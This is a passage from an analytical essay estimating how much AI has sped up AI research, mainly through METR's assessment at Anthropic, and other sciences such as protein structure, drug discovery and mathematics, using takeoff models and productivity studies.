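| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for algorithms suited to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Easy gains run out before full automation | 1.2 |

Progress would therefore accelerate at first, though only a little. Davidson and Houlden say r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. Their estimate of 1.2 would be 3 without the last two adjustments and 0.6 without the first. The estimate is thus a judgement about how several large corrections balance, and it gives little reason to be confident that r is above 1.

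Progress in the simulation eventually slows as software approaches its limits. To estimate these limits, Davidson and Houlden compare AI with people. They assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in thirty years of learning. AI could also learn more efficiently than people, who spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work and can't copy what others know. They guess that software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace before reaching its limits.

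They find a 57% chance that the software loop brings at least three years of AI progress within one year, and an 18% chance that it brings at least ten. A year of AI progress means a year of total progress at the recent rate, half of which they attribute to software and half to computing power. Producing three years of total progress through software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software progress.

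Most of this result comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress stayed at its initial speed for the whole year, it would have to run at six times the old rate to produce three years of total progress, and at twenty times to produce ten. With the range that Davidson and Houlden use for the initial speed-up, the chances of starting at least that fast are about 60% and 17%, almost the same as in the full simulation. Their odds therefore mainly reflect a guess about how much faster research would run at the start, and are only weak evidence about whether the loop would sustain itself.

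### The faster forecast in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* supports *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. According to Davidson and Houlden, it gives a multiplier of 5 for a "superhuman coder", which programs as well as the best people but has weaker research judgement, and 417 for a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best people at everything in the field. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached these figures by estimating the gains from using plentiful AI labour to run smaller experiments, choose and design them better, and waste less computing power.

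The jump from 5 to 417 shows how much the forecast depends on the AI's judgement. An AI that knows which experiments to run may need far fewer of them, but it is hard to check whether better judgement could save that much. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked AI researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the typical answer was 40%. From this and some other assumptions, they calculated that full automation, as Davidson and Houlden define it, would make software progress 21 times as fast. The researchers probably have a reasonable idea of what a tenfold cut would do, but automation would leave hundreds of times less computing power for each hour of thought.

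In the median forecast, eight months pass between the superhuman coder and an AI far better at AI research than any person, and another five before AI is superhuman at every mental task. Davidson and Houlden roughly equate these thirteen months with ten years of progress, a multiplier of about nine. In their own model, the chance of anything faster is about 20%.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who expect ordinary work to matter more than research, doubt that software progress of this kind could continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. At a threefold gain a year, that is only about two years' worth of progress.

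### How long each round of improvement takes

Models in which progress reaches infinity assume that each improvement immediately helps find the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before using it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time* and shows that it limits what kind of growth is possible.

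If every round takes at least three months, AI can go through at most four rounds a year. Suppose the first round doubles its ability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight and the fourth by sixteen. Ability then rises about a thousandfold in a year. This growth is faster than exponential, since each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, but ability never becomes infinite. For that to happen, the rounds would have to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a limited time.

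Davidson and Houlden consider the same problem in one version of their model, where companies use some of their software gains to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever progress becomes twice as fast. This hardly changes their odds, but this version assumes that training can keep getting shorter. A training run that now takes three months would have to take eleven days when progress was eight times as fast, and three days when it was thirty-two times as fast. Ord thinks that each kind of improvement has a minimum time, ranging from seconds for changing the tools around a model to decades for developing a new way of making chips.

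He thinks it plausible that AI progress would go through three phases. Growth would speed up as AI took over the work from people and each round became shorter. It would then settle at a fast but steady rate when the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off as AI approached some limit. The acceleration in the first phase would be real, but data from that phase could not show how long it would last. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would not show that AI's ability was heading for infinity.

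### When revenue pays for more chips

All these estimates hold the number of chips fixed, so they leave out the second loop, in which AI's revenue pays for more chips and data. To include it, Cunningham and colleagues draw on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), in which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues work out the conditions for acceleration in a network of connected loops.

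In the simplest version, the strengths of the loops add up, and an acceleration sustains itself only if their sum exceeds 1. The three loops are the algorithm loop, the loop in which revenue pays for larger training runs and more data, and the loop in which revenue pays for more research computing. For example, strengths of 0.56, 0.25 and 0.25 would be enough, although no loop could sustain an acceleration alone.

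The revenue loops are slower, because companies have to sell their products, build data centres and wait for chip factories. They may also stop when investors or the economy can't pay for further growth. But part of this feedback already happens before the revenue arrives, because AI companies pay for much of their computing power with money from investors, who decide how much to invest based on what they expect AI to earn later.

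### A large gain from a weak loop

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and AI software first doubles one month after full automation. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still become about 30 times as good in ten months, but it would improve only about fourfold in the second year.

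The same is true before full automation, while staff and chips are still growing. In the model with three elasticities, a feedback loop of strength s eventually makes algorithmic efficiency grow 1 / (1 − s) times as fast as it would without feedback, given the same growth in staff and chips.

| Strength of the loop | Long-run growth compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
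| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

At the strength implied by Anthropic's self-reported gain, feedback would more than double the long-run growth of algorithmic efficiency. At a strength of 0.9, feedback would make that growth ten times as fast, though progress would still slow down if staff and chips stopped growing. Small errors in measuring the strength of the feedback matter more as it gets stronger. In the table, raising the strength from 0.3 to 0.4 makes growth about 17% faster, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

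## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Outsiders trying to measure how much AI speeds up AI research have mostly had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November. The main conclusion is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

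### A steeper line on one index

The strongest public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. METR analyzed how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Each point on Epoch AI's index corresponds to a roughly fixed percentage increase in effective compute. If the same holds for Anthropic's version, and effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, a rate 1.9 times as high would now require it to grow almost eightyfold a year (10 to the power 1.9).

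The confidence interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of fitting the trend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it fitted the trend in other ways. An estimate of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration to explain.

The result also depends on models that nobody outside the company could use. The Indian Express reports that METR had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these models also change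 the shape of the trend. Several of them are on the steeper line, which makes it less likely that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. One could still argue that from the public models alone, and the later models cover only a few months.

METR's overall judgement of "about twice" draws on more than the index, and its range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the confidence interval. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer or a marking scheme can check the answer. METR says it could be too high, partly because the index focuses on such tasks and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before the autumn of 2025. It could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes risen less than AI's practical effects.

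### Was it just more computing power?

A company can also improve its models faster by making its training runs grow faster. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas of its work and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. By METR's account, training runs could have kept growing, as they did before October 2025, but their growth did not speed up along with the scores.

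Redwood Research attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half to computing power. If progress from that source continues at its old rate, the rest has to be 2.35 times as fast under the first estimate, or 2.8 times as fast under the second, for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have several other causes, such as more staff, better data or more chips for experiments. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure it calls substantially uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large role early in the acceleration, in late 2025. Separating the causes takes judgement because there is no comparison case in which Anthropic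 did the same work without AI.

The result went against expectations, which gives some reassurance that METR's team did not simply find what it was looking for. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Even after seeing the data, METR's team did not fully agree, though most of those who worked on the project came to think a doubling was likely.

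METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no sign that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months. This is weak evidence on the unresolved question of whether AI companies can replace computing power with thought. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its conclusion.

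### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check most of this. thezvi quotes METR as saying that it submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data. In a few cases, Anthropic had already withheld information from METR that it considered too sensitive.

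Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate analysis by Anthropic.

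The explanation is plausible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal. Seeing the missing evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It is hard to say which way this would influence the company, because rapid progress may attract investors but also worry regulators.

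Anthropic's public account has been more modest than its private one at least once. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The private version also said that the central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. Still, METR concluded that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

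| Estimate for Anthropic in 2026 | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | significant, but below 2 |
| One indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's index trend, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same trend with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
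| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because all of them rest on Anthropic's data and several use the same index.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher number. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's most capable model said AI made them about twelve times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

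Both figures could be correct, because a company's progress depends on more than how productive each person is. Suppose Anthropic's research time is split equally between work that employees do with AI and waiting for experiments and training runs. If the work became twelve times as fast and the waiting time did not change, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 1.85 times.

Redwood Research's less strict formula raises the productivity gain to the power 0.55, so a twelvefold gain would make AI research 3.9 times as fast. This is more than the 2.35 to 2.8 times that would explain the index. The formula would match the index if the exponent were between 0.34 and 0.41, which is within the range that Redwood Research considers plausible, or if the exponent is right but employees are only about five to six and a half times as productive.

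Timing also explains some of the difference. The polls describe October 2026, while the index trend covers the whole year before it. For most of that year, employees had weaker models and reported smaller gains, such as fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview. Research done in the spring and summer also accounts for much of the quality of a model that finished training in September. If the October gains are real, Anthropic's scores should rise even faster in 2027.

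The answers are probably too high as well. According to Infobae, METR considered them very weak evidence because people put little effort into them. Months earlier, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff, change how it framed the questions and offer finer-grained answer choices. METR also asked for other kinds of evidence that might warn of an acceleration earlier.

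### Developers who felt faster

METR has good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. In a trial that ran from February to June 2025, it gave sixteen experienced open-source programmers real tasks from projects they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took about 20% longer with AI.

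The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested early 2025 tools on people who already knew their code thoroughly, and later systems can do much longer tasks without help. But the gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed is still relevant, because workplace polls rely on the same kind of estimate that the programmers got wrong.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. This time, programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although neither result was statistically significant. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) also calls the new data an unreliable signal. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks that they might have had to do without it. The trial therefore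 tended to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most.

This makes the best kind of experiment hard to repeat just as the answer becomes more interesting. METR's later studies, the analysis of its own staff's transcripts and the survey of 349 technical workers, found larger gains, but neither randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. The survey's median answer, a 1.4- to 2-fold rise in the value of people's work, is far below twelvefold. Its respondents answered in early 2026 and mostly worked outside Anthropic, so the difference partly reflects better models and heavier use of AI at Anthropic.

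### How much the agents finish alone

Companies have also begun to measure how much research AI agents complete by themselves. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in October its agents succeeded without help on 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied greatly between kinds of work.

If OpenAI's researchers had given every such task to an agent and done the failed ones themselves, they would still have had to do 77% of the work in March and 54% in October. Assuming that checking took no time, this part of their research would have run about 1.3 times as fast as without agents in March and 1.85 times as fast in October, so its speed would have less than doubled even though the success rate doubled. Any time spent checking would lower both figures. Agents also do better at some kinds of work than others, so people would increasingly be left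 with the kinds that agents fail at, and those would limit the overall speed.

Anthropic has a broader measure, an index of automated research that estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so any blind spot Claude has about the quality of its own work could also affect the index.

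Even taken at face value, 26% is not enough to explain a doubling. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and nothing else sped up, research would run 1.35 times as fast. Most of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with work they still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

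A share of the work is also different from a share of the progress. An agent may run hundreds of small tests while people make the two or three decisions that determine how good the next model is. This is a problem for forecasts based on the index. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI trends whom thezvi quotes, projects from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the index rose from almost nothing to its current level in six months, and the work Claude took over first was probably the easiest to hand over.

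An independent test gives a less favourable picture of what agents can do unaided. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

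Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge someone else's answer unusually strictly. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, and the test used weaker models than Anthropic had by October. Even so, the test suggests that agents became good at carrying out research before they became good at deciding what a result means or whether it is worth reporting. Such an agent could save an experienced researcher a lot of time without being able to replace them.

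### More code than software

Speeding up programming can lead to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads showed no corresponding increase.

If both figures describe the same developers, each 1% increase in coding activity came with an increase of about 0.25% in releases. The effort that didn't lead to releases may have gone into code that needed rewriting, experiments that nobody finished, or waiting for people to review and test the results. The downloads also suggest that users need only so much new software.

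The same elasticity would turn Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code into a gain of about 1.7 times. This is close to METR's estimate, but that may be a coincidence. Anthropic doesn't need to find customers for an internal tool that makes its training runs more efficient, so it should lose less of the gain than a developer who publishes an app, but its final product depends on scarce chips as well as code. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done, under every economic model he tried, but he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. The findings on releases and downloads give some reason to doubt this.

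Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three stages in the company's use of AI. Until 2023, people wrote the code and documents themselves. They then used chatbots for short pieces of code, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files. Output is hard to compare across these stages because people write different code when writing it takes almost no effort. An engineer who once wrote one careful script may now ask an agent for ten versions and keep the best.

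### One company and the whole field

METR's report covers only Anthropic, and one company can speed up without the whole field doing so, most simply by catching up with its rivals. If Anthropic had been four months behind in October 2025 and had drawn level over the next year while the leaders kept their old pace, it would have made sixteen months of progress in twelve. That would account for a speed-up of 1.33, about a third of the increase from 1 to 1.9. To explain the whole increase, Anthropic would have had to start almost eleven months behind, which seems unlikely because it already had some of the best models.

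Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised a similar possibility some months before METR's report. It noted that revenue from advanced AI seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, but that Anthropic's revenue growth might slow to the rate of the whole field now that the company had caught up with OpenAI. Todd also suspected that Mythos did well because of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR's finding on training compute weakens this second explanation for the year as a whole.

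A speed-up at one company has its full effect on the field only once that company takes the lead. Suppose the company starts six months behind the leader and then progresses twice as fast. It catches up after six months, and from then on the best available AI improves at the company's pace. Over the first year, the company makes two years of progress, but the best available AI advances by only one and a half.

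METR's result is also less certain because its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the higher figure could still be right. At 1.4, the acceleration would be less than half as large as at 1.9.

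Measurements of the whole field have a different weakness, which is that they give little evidence about causes. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 coincided with the first reasoning models, which people developed when AI could do little research on its own. Since the field can accelerate without much help from AI, a faster trend in 2026 would not by itself show that AI was the cause. To find out, somebody would have to do at OpenAI and Google DeepMind what METR did at Anthropic.

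### What forecasters expected in 2025

METR's result also allows a first check on the August 2025 forecast survey. In that survey, the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, and the median expert gave 20%. According to the summary of METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, AI agents might match people at months-long research projects "in under a decade" if trends held. Some extrapolations now put that point in 2028, at least for AI research.

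Progress has not sped up threefold, even at Anthropic. To count in the survey, the faster pace had to last two years. If Anthropic's progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate in the first year, it would have to run at 4.1 times that rate in the second to average three. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027. If progress then ran at twice the old rate and rose steadily, it would have to reach four times the old rate by the end of 2028 for the same average.

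But the two comparisons use different baselines. METR measured Anthropic against 2024 and 2025, when AI was already improving faster than before, while the survey used a six-year period. If progress in METR's baseline period was already 1.5 times as fast as in the survey's six years, a further 1.9-fold speedup would make it 2.85 times as fast. That is nearly the threefold rate, though that pace would still have to last two years.

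The forecasters may also have been thinking of the whole field rather than its fastest company, and they were asked about effective compute, which METR's index reflects only indirectly. The report therefore doesn't show that they were wrong, but it does make 8% look low, since one leading company seems to have covered a good part of the distance within fifteen months of the survey. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

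## How much AI has sped up other sciences so far

Faster AI research will affect most people mainly through fields such as medicine, materials and energy. To see whether AI has sped up other sciences, researchers have mostly counted scientific papers, which are much easier to count than discoveries.

### Scientists who use AI publish more

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They came from arXiv (fields such as physics and mathematics), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the wording of the two versions. They counted each scientist as a user from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted, and compared users' output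 before and after that date with the output of similar scientists who showed no sign of using AI.

After adopting AI, scientists posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The gains were largest for scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions (43% to 89%) and smaller for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (24% to 46%). This suggests much of the benefit came from making it easier to write in English.

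Faster writing could explain the whole increase. If users worked the same hours as before, posting 36% more papers means they spent 26% less time on each, and posting 60% more means they spent 37% less. If writing used to take half the time spent on a paper, AI could have produced these increases by cutting writing time by between a half and three-quarters, without speeding up any experiments or calculations.

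Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. Scientists chose when to adopt it, and some may have done so because they already had several papers to finish. The detector also has more chances to pick up AI use by people who write more papers. However, the data end before reasoning models arrived, so they provide little evidence about what newer systems can do.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, report a much larger gap between scientists who used AI and those who did not. They searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, for research that used AI methods. For most of that period, those methods were machine learning applied to scientific data, not chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year, received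 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

These figures compare different people, so they do not show that AI tripled anyone's output. A well-funded laboratory with plenty of data would probably publish more than others even without AI, and it would also find AI more useful. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish the cause. The teams behind AI papers were also 19% smaller, which would be a saving in labor if their papers were as demanding as other papers.

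Large gains for individual users may still add little to science as a whole. Only 0.75% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined used AI. Even if none of those papers would have existed without AI, it would have increased the number of papers by less than 1% over the whole period, though by more in recent years.

### Do more papers mean more knowledge?

Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of a preprint's quality. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern.

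Polished writing no longer helps editors guess which papers deserve attention. If scientists submit 50% more papers and reviewers have no more time, each paper gets a third less attention. So some of the time authors save is offset by extra work for reviewers and readers, and more weak papers may get through.

AI may also lead more scientists to work on the same questions. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place papers on a map where similar papers lie close together. Papers that used AI were spread 4.63% less widely than other papers, apparently because they clustered around topics with plenty of data. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that some groups were unknowingly doing overlapping work. Such duplication lowers λ, the elasticity of progress with respect to effort.

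But Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent papers. These findings are compatible, since scientists can read more widely while still studying the same popular problems.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in whole fields, using the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics stayed about the same in physics and mathematics. It narrowed in computer science, but that trend began long before ChatGPT. An apparent narrowing in health and life sciences came largely from standard passages, such as those on licences and authors' roles. If AI papers are still a small share of most fields, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found could be real but hardly affect the results for whole fields.

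The number of papers grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics, and Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to language models. Growth in mathematics was slight outside Asia. The number of papers in health and life sciences rose a lot from 2023, but this was probably a recovery from the pandemic. The clearest changes were in vocabulary. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore", and 199 became rarer, including "good".

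This is good evidence that AI had not transformed how scientists write by 2025, but weaker evidence about how much they discover. Researchers could find twice as many useful drugs and still describe them in papers of the usual length and format.

### AlphaFold and the steps around it

Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape almost instantly, while finding one by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape helps determine what a protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Scientists worked out some 130,000 different protein structures in about fifty years. In July 2021, DeepMind released predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins.

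Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that researchers continued to publish experimental protein structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release. Many used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point for interpreting their own measurements. By the end of 2024, they did so for more than half of the structures that had no close relative among those already solved by experiment.

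Hill and Stein then compared research on proteins with an experimentally solved structure and proteins without one. About 8% of the roughly 570,000 proteins in a curated database were already solved, so AlphaFold added little information about them. For the rest, its prediction was often the first detailed structure available. Research on the unsolved proteins rose by an average of 16 to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, and the increase reached 35 to 40% by 2024. With a broader definition of "solved", the average increase was 7 to 17%.

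The comparison does not show how much of this research was additional, since some scientists may have switched from solved to unsolved proteins. Before AlphaFold, solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers per protein as unsolved ones, which implies that unsolved proteins accounted for about 39 to 56% of the research. Even if no scientists switched, a 16 to 25% rise in research on unsolved proteins would therefore increase the total by only about 6 to 14%. This rough estimate is far below what a count of the laboratory hours AlphaFold replaced would imply.

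Google DeepMind (2025) gives a more favourable account, citing an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a group that studies innovation policy. The analysis linked 550,000 publications to AlphaFold directly or indirectly. Researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures, and clinical articles were twice as likely to cite work linked to it. Google DeepMind supported the analysis, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods and conclusions.

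If AlphaFold users submitted 40% more novel structures while the overall total hardly changed, structural biology as a whole may not have sped up by 40%. The most productive laboratories may have been the ones that adopted AlphaFold, or its users may have replaced easier structures with more novel ones.

Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether possible drugs bind to particular proteins, an early step in drug discovery. They found no significant shift toward proteins with newly predicted structures by 2024, though the estimate is imprecise and excludes tests that companies keep private. A shortage of promising proteins probably doesn't explain the result, since by one estimate drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

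A more likely reason is that a protein's shape does not show whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Scientists have to test that in cells and animals. Research linking proteins with newly predicted shapes to disease has increased, so drug development may follow later. But many other steps remain, including toxicity, solubility and clinical testing (*Quo Vadis?*, 2026). If finding a structure took one year of a twelve-year drug programme, making that step instant would speed up the programme by only about 9%.

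### Drugs designed with AI

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda, which owns the drug, reports that about 70% of patients in its main trials had clear or almost clear skin after sixteen weeks, and it expects the agency's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

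Zasocitinib is a doubtful test of how much AI speeds up drug discovery. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* calls the drug AI-designed, but the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. That company's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". The drug also targets a protein that researchers already knew was promising. Approval would show that computers can help design a good drug, which was already fairly clear, but not how much modern AI speeds up the process.

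Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test because generative AI proposed both the protein to target and the molecule. In an early trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over twelve weeks in those taking the highest dose and fell by 20 in those taking a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. A trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its main results are due around October 2029. Other candidates have failed, including one that developers dropped during its first safety trials.

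Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has taken longer than it expected to start clinical trials. Its head, Demis Hassabis, had said that its first drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding that November, it still described its first programmes as moving "towards clinical trials". Five years without a trial may be normal for a new drug company, but it is not evidence of a large speed-up, and the new funding shows only that investors expect one.

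### Mathematics and the laboratory bench

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that mathematics will gain more from AI than fields with slow experiments. The evidence from 2026 fits that prediction but doesn't measure the gains. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

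The papers that Bekkerman and colleagues analysed include about 280,000 in mathematics over eleven years, so 722 manuscripts is roughly ten days' worth. This comparison doesn't measure quality. One of the 722 could matter more than a year of ordinary papers, or most could be correct answers to questions that few people had asked. Estimating a speed-up from the manuscripts would require knowing how long mathematicians would have taken to reach the results they consider worth having.

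Checking can become a bottleneck even in mathematics. If an expert needed two weeks to check each manuscript by hand, checking the whole set would take one person about 29 years. A proof in Lean removes most of this work, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Biology has no equivalent of Lean, because whether a cell survives depends on the cell and on how people handle it.

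A randomised trial shows how much hands-on laboratory work matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, who were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

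AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, completing all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69%, compared with 55% of the others), and they succeeded about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates could also have been chance.

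So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through most procedures, even when they did not finish.

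The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily spot these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show hand technique. The trial shows that AI models can score high on written biology tests and still have little measurable effect on lab work. It does not show how AI affects professional research, because newer models probably make fewer mistakes and trained biologists would catch more of them.

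Automated laboratories could avoid the problem of untrained lab workers by letting AI control the equipment. Hao and colleagues cite systems driven by ChatGPT that have helped some chemists and materials scientists run more experiments. But discoveries may not increase in proportion. If a robot runs ten times as many tests but each is half as likely to produce something useful, the laboratory finds five times as much. The gain is even smaller if people must repeat the promising tests by hand.

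### The overall rate of science

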